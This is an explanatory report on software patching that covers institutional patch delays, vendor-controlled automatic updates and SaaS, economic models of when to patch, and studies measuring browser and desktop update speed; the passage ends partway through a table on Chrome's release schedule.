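# Automatic updates and cloud centralization as ways around slow customer patching

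## Why customers patch slowly and how vendors act for them

A security patch is a change to software that removes a flaw an attacker could use. The company that makes the software, called the vendor, writes the patch, and traditionally each customer decides when to install it. Many organizations take weeks or months, during which the flaw is publicly known and still present on their machines.

Vendors can take over the decision to patch. They can make programs update themselves, host the software and let customers use it over the internet, or repair the cloud platform beneath their customers' systems. In all these forms of central push, a vendor or operator delivers a fix or defence to many customers without each of them having to decide. Central push is fast, but it can also expose all of those customers to the same mistake on the same day, so the case for it depends heavily on how customers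 were using the time they took to patch.

### The life of a patch

An outside researcher, an attacker or Microsoft itself may find a flaw in Windows, but Microsoft handles every step of the repair up to release. According to Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), AI scanners now search the Windows code, a second system filters out false alarms, and engineers work on fixes for the flaws that remain. Testers try each fix in a range of environments. Microsoft then releases it, normally in a monthly security update, with public guidance on the flaws the update fixes.

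After a vendor releases a patch, the customer handles nearly every step, unless the vendor has arranged otherwise. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes these steps. The organization ranks the patch against others that are waiting, schedules it, downloads it, checks that the file is genuine and perhaps tests it. It then distributes the patch to its machines, installs it, and does anything else needed for it to take effect, such as restarting the program or the computer. Afterwards, someone should check that the patch is in effect and keep checking, since a user can uninstall it and a restored backup can bring the old version back.

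After an update is installed, a machine may keep running the old code until it restarts, so it can look patched when it is not. Administrators typically allow three to five days before forcing a restart, according to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Chris_Tulip, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators. A hotpatch, a fix that takes effect in running software, removes this wait, but not every month, because hotpatches build on a full "baseline" update that does need a restart. Microsoft said the June 2026 update would be a baseline and that it expected the next restart-free update in August (*Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update*, 2026).

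The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its taking effect on a given machine. During this time the fix itself helps attackers, who take new patches apart to learn what they repair. The American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ACSC) and the FBI warn software makers of this in *Safe Software Deployment* (2024). With open-source code, the gap can open before release. A fix to Google's Chrome browser lands in a public codebase before the updated browser reaches users, and Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* cites a shorter interval as a benefit of more frequent releases. The vendor can therefore cause part of the patch gap, and customers cannot close that part by patching faster.

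### Why a well-run organization waits

Institutional lag is the part of the patching delay caused by an organization's testing, approvals, staffing and maintenance schedules rather than by the lack of a fix. Much of it is deliberate. A careful organization runs regression tests to check that whatever worked before the patch still works after it, and a manager has to approve the change. Installation then waits for a maintenance window, an agreed period when the system may go down. Sometimes it is also held up by a change freeze, during which nobody may alter the system.

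Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied patching at an Australian state health agency and the multinational company that patched its 1,500 servers. They used minutes of the two organizations' patch meetings from October 2016 to May 2021. The agency's timetable allowed four weeks from a patch's release to its installation, so a server could stay exposed for that long even if the patch met every deadline. Of 232 completed tasks, the researchers excluded 43, for reasons such as duplication or missing dates. Of the remaining 189, 132 (70%) were late. This figure may well overstate how often ordinary patches were late, because the minutes recorded matters that someone had raised and might have left out uneventful installations.

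The researchers counted 417 reasons for the delays in the 132 late tasks, an average of just over three per task, so removing any single cause would often have left a task late anyway. The most common reason, at 24.9%, was poor coordination between teams, customers and vendors. Waiting for someone to supply a report, a schedule or server details accounted for another 16.8%. 54% of the delays arose during deployment, when machines have to go down.

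In one entry, a team wanted to move a server's patching from midnight to six in the morning because it conflicted with a backup, and five weeks later the business side had not replied. A change freeze from mid-November to early December pushed a hospital's patching off its normal dates, and the people responsible estimated that redoing schedules added 15 to 20 hours of work a month. An upgrade of old versions of Internet Explorer, planned for one week, took eleven months, and for part of that time a price quote was awaiting a team's approval.

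An agency that outsources its patching has more coordinating to do than most, and two organizations in one sector are a narrow basis for ranking the causes of delay. Still, *A Grounded Theory of the Role of Coordination in Software Security Patch Management* (2021), from the same research group, cites earlier work that also attributes most patching delay to coordination and similar matters.

Legacy systems made all of this worse. Patches often depended on or conflicted with legacy software, and upgrading or retiring these systems was also risky because most of them ran the agency's critical medical services. Resolving one such problem could take months.

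Some delays come from outside the organization. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that makers of safety-critical equipment in regulated industries may require customers to hold back an update until testing and certification are complete, and that a customer who installs it sooner can lose the warranty and future support. Other organizations are only allowed to use cryptography that has passed a government validation, and the new version may not have passed it yet.

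Customers also reasonably fear that a patch will break something. Microsoft released a Windows security update on 9 December 2025 and had to issue an emergency repair on 18 December because the update had disrupted message queuing, a service that business programs use to pass work to one another. The next monthly update, released on 13 January 2026, needed an emergency repair after four days. Microsoft's *Windows message center* lists both episodes. An affected organization that waited ten days to install the December update could have avoided the queuing fault, but its systems would have had publicly known security holes during that time.

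Souppaya and Scarfone think organizations get this balance wrong. Managers tend to fear an outage from patching more than one from an attack, because they see the first as self-inflicted and the second as somebody else's doing. But disruption from patching, they argue, is largely controllable, unlike disruption from an attack. This seems right, but patching is controllable mainly because the customer picks the moment, can test beforehand and has staff standing by. Customers lose some of that control when a vendor installs the patch on its own schedule.

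### Degrees of vendor control

How much it takes away varies a great deal. The arrangements below run from least to most vendor control.

| Arrangement | Who decides that the fix goes in | Who can refuse | What stays the customer's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The customer | The customer, by doing nothing | Everything after release |
| Automatic download | The vendor sends the file; the customer decides whether to install it | The customer | Testing, installation, restart |
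| Automatic installation with opt-out | The vendor, unless the customer objects | The customer, by changing a setting | Knowing that the setting exists; any restart; checking the result |
| Forced update | The vendor | Nobody for long; at most the user can delay briefly | Any restart; dealing with whatever breaks |
| Evergreen SaaS | The supplier | Nobody, short of leaving the service | Accounts, permissions, data, connected systems |
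| Repair of the cloud platform | The cloud provider | Nobody, short of leaving the platform | Whatever the customer runs on top |

The right to opt out of automatic updates is less useful than it seems, because administrators may not know they need to use it. Windows Autopatch is a Microsoft-managed service that automates updates for Windows and Office, and administrators can pause its updates or roll them back, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates* explains. In May 2026 it began installing hotpatches by default on eligible devices. In a comment under Chris_Tulip's announcement, one administrator wrote that his organization had never enrolled in the part of the service he knew as Autopatch, and asked whether the change would affect it. He was told that it would unless he switched a new setting to "Block". Presumably many other administrators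 neither read the announcement nor asked.

With SaaS, or software as a service, the supplier runs the program and customers use it over the internet. Customers have no copy on their premises to update, so the supplier can keep the program "evergreen", meaning always at its newest version. Customers' maintenance windows and change freezes don't delay these updates. The supplier's patches can't fix customers' own mistakes, however, such as leaving an account open to a former employee or giving a connected program too many permissions.

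A hyperscale provider, one of the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that run cloud computing at global scale, can patch the layer that divides one physical machine among many customers without asking any of them. But a customer who rents a bare virtual machine still has to patch the operating system and the programs inside it. The provider has almost no control over that software, so institutional lag still delays patching there.

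### Program updates, content updates and staged rollout

A vendor can also change what installed software does without replacing the program, by sending a content or configuration update. Such an update contains new data or settings, such as a description of an attack for a security product to look for. Customers' approval procedures tend to focus on program versions, so content updates can bypass them.

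CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon sensor watches customers' computers for attacks, let customers delay updates to the sensor program but not to its detection content. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could run the newest version of the program or either of the two before it. The company's cloud sent the latest detection content even to customers who stayed two versions behind. CrowdStrike accurately describes this content as configuration data, not code, but the program still has to read it, and in July 2024 a defective content file crashed Windows machines around the world.

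Vendors usually guard against faulty updates with staged rollout, which means releasing an update to a small share of machines first and to more only if those keep working properly. CISA, the FBI and ACSC recommend that the vendor's own staff use the new version first, followed by a small group of customers (the "canary" stage). The agencies also recommend that the vendor watch for faults, widen the release step by step, and have a way to stop it in an emergency. A SaaS supplier can do the same by updating a few of its servers or by sending a little of its traffic to the new version. CrowdStrike already staged its program releases before the outage, but it was only afterward that it promised to stage detection content too. Each pause to watch for faults lengthens the patch gap for customers who get the update later, and the agencies let vendors decide how fast to release an urgent security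 fix. Staging also works only if the early machines resemble the later ones. The Windows queuing fault of December 2025 primarily affected managed business systems, so a trial on home computers would very likely have missed it.

### From Windows Update to the cloud

Vendors took on these powers in roughly the order of the table. Windows Update began in 1998 as a website where Windows 98 users could download fixes, and automatic updating followed in 2000 with Windows Me. Google launched Chrome in 2008 with an updater that downloaded and installed new versions silently in the background. Chrome's release schedule has since shortened to every four weeks from 2021 and every two weeks from September 2026, with weekly security updates from 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). Google keeps a slower channel, Extended Stable, for organizations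 that can't manage that pace.

Windows 10, released in 2015, made updates compulsory for home users. Until 2026, users could pause them for no more than five weeks. TechSpot's *Windows Insiders can now pause updates indefinitely, in 35-day increments* describes forced updates as one of Microsoft's most controversial policies. Over the same years, customers stopped having to install much of their business software. Salesforce had sold customer-management software over the web since its founding in 1999, and Microsoft launched Office 365, its subscription service for email and documents, in 2011.

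Microsoft has also given users more control over updates. Its *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) announced in April that people testing early versions of Windows could renew a 35-day pause on updates as often as they liked, and could restart a computer without installing a pending update. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11* describes this as the first change to the mandatory update policy in over a decade. The change reached the general public on 14 July, according to Endicott's *Windows 11 finally lets you pause updates forever (with a catch)* (2026). Five days earlier, Microsoft had urged customers to install security updates as soon as possible because AI was speeding up both the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Within a few months, the company made it easier for individual users to delay patches and turned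 on faster patching by default for organizations.

The classification that Souppaya and Scarfone use suggests that central push moves risk to the supplier rather than removing institutional lag. They list patching as a way of mitigating risk, but they put SaaS under transferring it, next to buying insurance. The comparison is a little generous to SaaS, because insurers prefer losses that strike their customers one at a time, and a supplier's mistake can cause a correlated failure, in which many customers go down at once because they share a supplier or a component. Still, a fair amount of the lag in the Australian minutes came from unanswered requests and unapproved paperwork, and could be removed without harm. The lag from testing is harder to remove. If a supplier can test well once on behalf of everyone, much of the customers' own testing was duplicated effort and can go. But if the supplier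 can't reproduce a hospital's old pathology system, the hospital will discover the clash on its live system.

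## Models of when to update and who should decide

A hospital worried that a patch will clash with its existing software can let other organizations install it first and see what breaks, but attackers can use the flaw while the hospital waits. The simplest models of patching weigh these two risks for one organization. Economists have added the harm that an unpatched machine does to other people's machines, which bears on whether the customer should have the choice at all.

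### How long to wait

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated late patching as a rational choice rather than negligence. After a vendor releases a patch, the chance that it contains an undiscovered fault falls as other people install it and report problems. Meanwhile, the chance of a break-in rises as attackers share tools that exploit the flaw the patch fixes. The paper recommends patching as soon as the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of not patching. The expected cost of patching is the cost of installing the patch, plus the chance that the patch is bad multiplied by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. The expected cost of not patching is the chance of a breach multiplied by the cost of recovering from one.

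A close relative of this model adds the two risks together and looks for the lowest total. Let h be the daily chance of a successful attack and L the loss from a breach. Let q₀ be the chance, on release day, that the patch is bad, and C the cost if it is. Finally, let τ (tau) measure how long other users take to expose faults: after every τ days, about 63% of the remaining risk of a bad patch has gone. The expected cost of waiting t days is then

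hLt + q₀C·e^(−t/τ)

The first term grows by the same amount every day, and the second shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. The total is lowest when one more day of exposure costs exactly as much as that day's waiting saves, which happens at

t* = τ ln(q₀C / τhL)

If this comes out negative, the organization should install the patch at once.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of patches are bad, a bad one costs $500,000, and τ is five days. Each day unpatched carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach costing $5 million, so hL is $500 a day. The best wait is then about seven days. If attacks become ten times as likely, it is best to install the patch immediately.

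| Days waited | Expected cost when exposure costs $500 a day | Expected cost when exposure costs $5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $7,000 | $20,500 |
| 7 | $6,000 | $37,500 |
| 14 | $7,600 | $70,600 |
| 28 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The last row shows the Australian health agency's four-week timetable. Even in the case where attacks are less likely, this timetable costs more than installing every patch on release day, as does any wait longer than about 20 days. With these figures, waiting no longer saves money once exposure costs $2,000 a day, which takes less than a tenfold rise in the likelihood of attack.

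The total risk is lowest when the falling risk drops as fast as the rising one grows. Beattie and colleagues say it is lowest when the two curves cross, which can be a different day. In the calmer case the difference hardly matters, since the curves cross after six days and the best time to patch is after seven. In the dangerous case, an organization that waits for the curves to cross patches after a day and a half at an expected cost of about $14,900, compared with $10,000 for patching immediately.

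The researchers went through 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws to find out how often patches are faulty. Of these entries, 112 had a patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches (18%). Three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the 20 faults were found within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the longest was 500.

These odds are much worse than the 2% in the illustration. With an 18% chance of a bad patch and faults surfacing at the median pace found in the study, the formula gives an optimal wait of about seven weeks. But that assumes every revised patch would have cost the customer $500,000, and many revisions were surely less serious. The team did not measure severity, as one of its members, Shostack, acknowledges in the mailing-list post *Microsoft and Security*. He also thinks administrators remember bad patches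 and forget good ones, which would lead them to overestimate q₀ and wait too long.

The chance of a breach was harder to estimate, because many victims report nothing and nobody knows how many vulnerable machines there are. The paper leaves each administrator to estimate it locally. For those who can't, it recommends patching after 10 or 30 days, when the discovery of faults in patches slows down. This advice is based on 20 bad patches, and the researchers say they would need more data to be sure the two points aren't accidents of the sample. It also doesn't account for attackers. A fixed ten-day wait might be reasonable for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but with AI shortening the time attackers need, it is a poor default for a flaw they are exploiting.

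### Somebody has to install it first

The organization in the illustration relies on other people installing the patch first for its τ of five days. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their suggested delay would work much less well if everyone followed it.

Waiting helps less as more organizations do it, because fewer early installers are left to expose faults. If faults take twice as long to surface, so that τ is ten days, the best wait is still about seven days, but the total expected cost rises from about $6,000 to about $8,500. If τ reaches 20 days, waiting saves nothing, and the organization should install the update immediately. A cautious organization therefore depends on less cautious ones that run similar systems.

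A vendor can arrange this order deliberately with a staged rollout. It can also find some faults within hours by watching crash reports from the first machines, whereas an administrator who relies on other users' complaints might need a week. Suppose exposure costs $5,000 a day, but the vendor's monitoring cuts τ from five days to twelve hours. The best wait is then about 17 hours, and the expected cost is back to about $6,000. So waiting can still lower the expected cost when attacks are fast, provided that faults surface faster as well.

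This is probably the best argument for central push in the timing model, but it applies only to faults that become apparent quickly. A 17-hour trial would miss corrupted files that nobody opens for a month. The model also covers only one customer's expected loss, so it leaves out correlated failure.

### The harm to everyone else

In the summer of 2001, the Code Red worm infected nearly 360,000 servers running Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released the patch about three weeks earlier (August, August and Shin, 2014, *Designing User Incentives for Cybersecurity*). Each infected server searched for more servers to infect, so owners who put off patching also put other people at risk. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and people tend to cause too much of it because they don't bear it themselves.

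*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) models the choice as a comparison of what each user gets. In simplified notation, v is how much the user values the software, from 0 to 1, and p is its price.

| Choice | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Test and install patches by hand | v − p − c |
| Stay unpatched | v − p − r·u·v − s·v |
| Accept automatic updates | v − d − a − f·v |

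Patching by hand costs c. Staying unpatched carries two risks, both of which grow with the system's value, v. The first, scaled by r, depends on u, the share of people who are also unpatched. A worm, for example, needs vulnerable machines to spread. The second, s, is the same however many people patch, as when an attacker has picked out one target. Automatic updates have a price d (equal to or lower than p), a small inconvenience cost a, and an expected loss f·v from patches that break something.

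A user choosing between the first two rows compares the cost of patching with her own expected loss. Staying unpatched also slightly raises u, and with it every other unpatched user's expected loss, but her row doesn't include this effect. More people therefore stay unpatched than would be best for the users as a group. The model probably understates the harm because it treats people who patch as completely safe, even though criminals also use infected machines to send spam and flood other people's websites with traffic.

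August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, used a model to compare compulsory patching with three alternatives: leaving users alone, paying a rebate to those who patch, and taxing use of the software. For paid software, a rebate was best when both the security risk and the cost of patching were high. If either was low, leaving users alone was best. For free software, a tax on use was usually best because it discourages use by people who care too little about the program to patch it.

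Mandatory patching did badly. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Tunca and August (2004) conclude that it generally lowers both the vendor's profits and the total benefit to society. Requiring everyone to patch makes every user pay the patching cost c, and people who get little from the software stop using it. In Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches*, Tunca instead recommends that vendors spend money on making patches reliable and easy to install.

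A forced update differs from a rule that customers must patch because the vendor does the work. The customer's cost is a instead of c, but the customer takes on the risk of a bad patch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testing and installing by hand costs a company $20,000 a year and accepting automatic updates costs it $2,000, but automatic updating brings a 1% yearly chance of an outage that the company's own testing would have prevented. Testing is worth the extra $18,000 only if the outage would cost more than $1.8 million. Most small firms would therefore do better to accept the updates, but a stock exchange would not.

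August, Dao and Kim find the same division when they let the vendor set prices. The most profitable policy is usually to charge extra for the right to refuse updates and give a discount to customers who surrender it. Customers with the most at stake pay to keep control and test their patches carefully, while many with less at stake take the discount. Forcing automatic updates on everyone always earns the vendor less. Microsoft's treatment of Windows 10, with compulsory updates for home users and more control for organizations, roughly resembled the policy of charging for control.

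In the model, charging for control over updates can reduce the total benefit even when it is best for the vendor. This can happen when automatic updates cause customers little trouble. The higher price shrinks the market, and some customers who used to test patches carefully accept riskier automatic ones to get the discount. The policy helps where few people would otherwise use automatic updates, or where it greatly reduces the patching burden on those who value the software most.

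August, August and Shin answer the objection that owners should decide what runs on their own machines by comparing patching to school vaccination rules and car emissions tests, and by pointing out that anyone could still pay to refuse under their scheme. They also expect that if most machines patch themselves on release day, attackers will gain less from taking patches apart to find the flaws and will put more effort into zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists yet. They think this would be more expensive for attackers, because attackers had until then preferred to work from patches. That was a fair inference in 2014, but AI tools that find new flaws cheaply weaken it.

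Making vendors liable for their customers' losses could backfire, because a vendor can reduce its liability by raising prices and having fewer customers. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008), in *Security Patch Management: Share the Burden or Share the Damage?*, modelled a vendor that releases patches on one schedule and a customer that installs them on another. The combined loss is lowest when the schedules coincide. Having the vendor pay part of the customer's patching costs can align the schedules, but liability alone cannot. Forced updates align the schedules automatically, but the customer still pays for whatever breaks. Forced updates also don't shorten the wait for the vendor to release a patch, which can be three weeks on a monthly schedule, and faster attacks make that wait more dangerous.

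Attacks in 2026 challenge two other assumptions in these models. August, Dao and Kim treat customers who patch by hand as protected, provided they patch reasonably promptly. The Australian agency did not patch promptly and was not protected. The organizations that the model leaves in control of patching are also the ones that lose most from each day of exposure, so their case for keeping control holds only if they can finish testing patches before attackers strike.

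The other assumption is that the danger to an unpatched machine depends partly on how many others are unpatched. If AI lets attackers go after every vulnerable machine individually, more of the risk will be independent of that number. In the model, once this independent risk is high enough, nobody chooses to stay unpatched and the externality disappears. A rebate would then pay customers to do what they already want to do. But customers who want to patch can still be held up by coordination, as the Australian agency was. None of these models includes that kind of delay, and central push could still help with it.

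### Testing update speed against real attacks

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, replaced assumed attack rates with a record of past attacks. They read more than 500 reports on 86 "advanced persistent threats", groups of skilled professional attackers who go after chosen targets, and built a database of just over 350 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020. Only 162 used a software flaw. The rest relied mostly on deceptive emails, which no patch would have stopped. Of the 162, 119 used only flaws that were already public, so even elite attackers depended heavily on known flaws.

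The researchers then asked how an imaginary company would have fared under different update policies. They took five Windows programs: Microsoft Office, the Java runtime, and Adobe's Flash Player, Acrobat Reader and Air. These covered 44% of the campaigns that used flaws, or about 72. For each month, the researchers checked whether a campaign could exploit the version that each policy would have installed.

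| Policy | Versions installed in 12 years | Share of campaigns that could have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every new version, after one month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Every new version, after three months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every new version, after seven months | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only after a flaw is published, with one month's delay | 44 | 61–67% |
| Only after a flaw is published, with three months' delay | 44 | 74–76% |

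Most of the reports gave only the month of an attack, so Di Tizio and colleagues calculated each result twice. They got the lower figure by assuming that the company updated before any attack in the same month, and the higher figure by assuming that the attack came first.

On the favourable assumption, the odds of compromise were 4.9 times as high for a company that delayed updates by one month as for one that updated immediately, and 9.1 times as high after three months. The difference in probability is smaller. With one month's delay, the share of campaigns that succeeded rose from 22% to 58%, a 2.6-fold increase. Even with immediate updates, the researchers estimate that between 14% and 33% of campaigns would succeed, a range that allows for the small sample.

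Under the unfavourable assumption that attackers always strike first within the month, even a company that updates immediately is open to 58% of the campaigns, compared with 64% for one that waits a month. The true figure for a prompt updater is between 22% and 58%, depending on what happens in the days just after release, which monthly data can't show. As attackers get quicker, they more often strike before the update is installed. A vendor that takes three weeks to complete a rollout would then provide much less protection than the headline figure of 4.9 suggests, while one that finishes in two days might provide most of it.

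The study's most surprising result is that a company could skip most updates with little added risk. A company that updated only after a flaw became public, with a month's delay, installed 44 versions instead of the 357 installed by a company that took every update a month late. It installed only 12% as many versions, but was open to 61–67% of campaigns, compared with 58–64% for the other company. Both companies were slow, however. A company that installed every update immediately did far better on the favourable assumption, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of updates gives nearly all the protection available.

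This suggests that vendors who force updates should separate security fixes from new features wherever they can. A customer who gets every version a month late takes on roughly eight times as many changes, each of which might break something, for almost no extra safety. These data support forcing customers to take security fixes within days much more strongly than forcing them to take every feature release eventually. However, a new version sometimes removes a flaw before anyone has published it, which benefits companies that update immediately but not those that wait for an announcement. Vendors would also have to pay to maintain old versions for customers who want the fixes without the features.

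The simulation counts no losses from bad updates, so it can show how much exposure a company would avoid by installing at once, but it can't show whether the company should. It assumes that every attack continues until 2020 once it has begun, which makes some old versions look more dangerous than they were. Its attackers also never adapt, though a real group that found one flaw patched might well try another. Flash Player has since disappeared from most computers, and the study didn't test server software. Given these limits, I expect the ranking of the policies to be more reliable than the exact percentages.

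### Leverage and the supply of new flaws

The New York Cyber Task Force, a group convened by Columbia University, made a broader case for acting centrally in *Building a Defensible Cyberspace* (2017). It argued that defenders should look for leverage, meaning measures that gain the most ground on attackers at the largest scale and lowest cost. Automatic updates were one of its examples. Before Code Red, the owners of about 360,000 servers each had to notice a patch, decide to install it and find the time. With automatic updates, Microsoft could have made that decision once. Pushing an update to more machines adds little to the cost, whereas manual patching adds work for every customer. However, a vendor's mistake, or an attacker who breaks into its update system, can affect just as many machines.

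The benefit of faster patching depends on which step is slow. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, modelled the race between patches and exploits, the programs that attackers write to use a flaw. About 80% of flaws already had a patch on the day they became public, and about half had an exploit within 50 days. Installation was by far the slowest step. After 100 days, about half of machines had the patch for a typical flaw.

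Lohn and Jackson's technical paper of the same title (2022) models the share of machines still unpatched t days after a fix becomes available as e^(−t/144). If customers installed patches five times as fast, this share would fall from about 50% to about 3% after 100 days. In the full model, which also includes the time needed to write patches and exploits, the same speed-up lowers the peak number of exposed flaws by about 25%. The brief adds that the number of exposed computers on day 100 would fall by "400 percent". A number of computers cannot fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means a fall to about a fifth.

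Writing patches faster would achieve much less, since most are ready anyway. The one-page summary of Lohn and Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* from Georgetown University's CSET considers what would happen if machines could write both patches and exploits instantly. About 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than at the time of the study, because attackers would gain weeks while defenders still waited for customers to install the fix. The model's 50-day figure for exploits is its most outdated part, and shortening it strengthens the case for automatic installation.

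Lohn and Jackson also modelled how quickly people and machines find flaws. The rate of discovery after t weeks of searching is C·t^(−α), where C is the initial rate and α determines how quickly the rate falls. Fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes, had an α of between 2 and 4. On the paper's figures, a fuzzer would find about 40 flaws in a program and then almost no more. Groups of human researchers had an α of about 0.4. They started more slowly but would find roughly 100 flaws in a year and more than 400 in ten years.

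When α is below 1, the formula predicts an unlimited number of flaws. Lohn and Jackson therefore worried that AI with human-like creativity would keep finding flaws for attackers to use and customers to patch, whereas a fuzzer that was merely faster could clear out the easy flaws before release. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that severe flaws tend to be superficial, so AI will find most of them and favour defenders in the long run, although slow patching and legacy systems will leave people exposed for a while. The disagreement is about how many serious flaws a program contains. Lohn and Jackson accept that the number must be finite, but they saw no sign in their data that human researchers were close to finding them all.

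Faster installation helps in either case, because a steady supply of flaws does less damage if each is open for two days instead of 100. It also means more updates and so more chances of a bad one. If 2% of patches are bad, a customer who installs 20 of them has a 33% chance of getting at least one bad patch. A vendor that pushes more fixes therefore needs to make each one safer to keep that risk from rising.

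The assumption that patches are mostly ready in time is also less reliable than in 2022. Anthropic, an AI company, used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and privately reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers. By 22 May 2026 the maintainers had patched 75, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Because the reports were private, these flaws might still have patches by the time they become public. But if attackers with similar tools find them before they are patched, customers will be exposed because there will be no update to install.

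## Measurements of update speed in browsers and operating systems

In Lohn and Jackson's model, about half of machines still lack a typical patch 100 days after its release. Vendors that install updates themselves have published much better figures since 2009, but most of these come from machines that were already easy to update, and some vendors count an update as finished before it protects anyone.

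### Downloaded, installed and active

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, divide a machine's part in an update into four steps. The machine discovers that an update exists, downloads it, installs it, and applies it, which means running the program with the changes in effect.

Suppose that three days after the release of a security update, 95 of a company's 100 computers have downloaded it, 80 have installed it and 45 have restarted. The company could truthfully report an update rate of 95%, 80% or 45%, but only the 45 restarted computers are safe from the flaw the update fixes.

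A vendor's servers record downloads, and security software can list the versions on a computer's disk, but neither record shows whether an old copy is still running in memory. Browsers are easier to measure because they send their version number to every website they visit, so a web server can record the version that is running.

### Four browsers in 2009

In early 2009, Chrome was the only popular browser whose users couldn't turn off automatic updates. Duebendorfer and Frei compared it with Firefox, Safari and Opera using anonymized logs from Google's web servers. They studied each browser's last four finished releases before mid-April 2009. For up to 21 days after each release, they measured the share of the browser's users each day who were running the new version. A Google cookie let them count each user's browser only once a day. They compared users only within the same major version,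 so someone still on Firefox 2 didn't count as having failed to install Firefox 3.0.8.

The table gives the result for each browser's best release.

| Browser | How often it checked for updates | What the user had to do | Share on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Every five hours | Restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Probably at least daily | Accept with one click, which restarted the browser | 85% |
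| Safari | Daily, weekly or monthly, as the user chose | Start the installation, often along with other Apple updates | 53% |
| Opera | Weekly | Download and reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions on the way | 24% |

The ten decisions are a more likely cause of Opera's poor result than infrequent checking, which can't explain most of it. A browser that checks every week will have notified nearly all its regular users of an update by day seven, but two weeks later three quarters of them still didn't have it.

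In the first few days after a release, Firefox had updated a slightly larger share of its users than Chrome. Firefox prompted users to restart, while Chrome waited for them to restart on their own. Google also controlled the speed of the rollout by initially notifying only some browsers of each new version. Silent updating therefore reached more people eventually, but not sooner. Chrome's approach protects more users if attackers need a month to build an exploit, but Firefox's might protect more if they need only two days.

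Differences between the browsers' users could account for some of the gap. Chrome had left its test phase only in December 2008, and people who choose such a new browser probably care more about software than most. The four browsers also differed in how often they checked for updates, how much users had to do to install them and which operating systems they ran on, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of silent updates. Duebendorfer and Frei's claim that their measurements "prove" silent updates most effective is therefore too strong.

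Duebendorfer worked for Google, which supplied the data and made Chrome, the browser that performed best. Frei was at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Their paper ends by encouraging other companies to try Google's updating software, which Google had just made free to use. Google's involvement probably doesn't explain a 73-point gap between Chrome and Opera, but it is a reason to check the result with data from another source.

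Safari provides better evidence about causes because two versions of the same browser can be compared. Version 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1 reached only 33%. Apple had begun requiring recent Mac operating system updates before the new browser would install, so users who hadn't kept the system current couldn't get the browser fix. The Australian health agency had the same problem on a larger scale, because its patches depended on legacy software that nobody could quickly replace.

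Even Chrome's updates missed 3% of users, which the researchers attribute partly to people who hadn't restarted the browser in three weeks. Internet cafés and test labs often restore the same read-only copy of a system each time a computer starts, which brings the old browser back. Firewalls can block the updater, and a few users remove it. Few of these cases involve a person deciding against an update, so taking away the right to refuse wouldn't help much.

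### Records from the machines themselves

Web logs contain little information about programs that don't visit websites. Other researchers have used telemetry from security products on millions of computers. Telemetry consists of records that installed software sends back to its maker.

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked 1,593 flaws in ten programs across 8.4 million Windows computers. Programs with automatic updating received patches significantly faster, but the median share of vulnerable machines already patched when an exploit came out was at most 14%. The team also found the same flawed code in more than one program, and vendors sometimes fixed their copies months apart. A user with an up-to-date browser could therefore still be open to the same attack through a document reader.

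*Patch Me If You Can* (Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) used data from more than 400,000 Windows machines to try to separate users' delays from vendors' delays in patching four programs. How often new flaws appeared and how quickly vendors issued patches mattered more than how promptly users installed them. For example, if a program has a new public flaw every two weeks, a user who always patches after one week is exposed half the time. To reduce that exposure much further, the user would have to patch much sooner or use a program with fewer flaws.

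The largest of these studies, *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019), examined 28,000 enterprises and found that patches for common desktop programs took over 200 days to reach 90% of machines. This is somewhat faster than Lohn and Jackson's curve, which takes about 330 days to reach 90%. The enterprises also patched faster than consumers, so institutional delays are not the only cause of slow patching. A household with no change freezes or approval meetings may still never get round to installing an update.

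All three studies predate the faster attacks of 2026. They all rely on computers whose owners had installed a security product and were probably a little more careful than average. They also mostly measure which version was installed on the disk, so they may count some machines as patched while the old version was still running.

### Chrome's shorter release schedule

Few people now refuse Chrome's updates, so most of the remaining delay comes before the release and after the download, and Google has tried to shorten both delays.

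The two-week schedule began with Chrome 153 on 8 September 2026. For each version, Google makes a "branch", a copy of the code that it prepares for release, and changes that miss the branch normally wait for the next one. The dates in Mason and Ravichandran's announcement show how much time this saves:

| | Four-week schedule | Two-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Time between branches | 28 days | 14 days |
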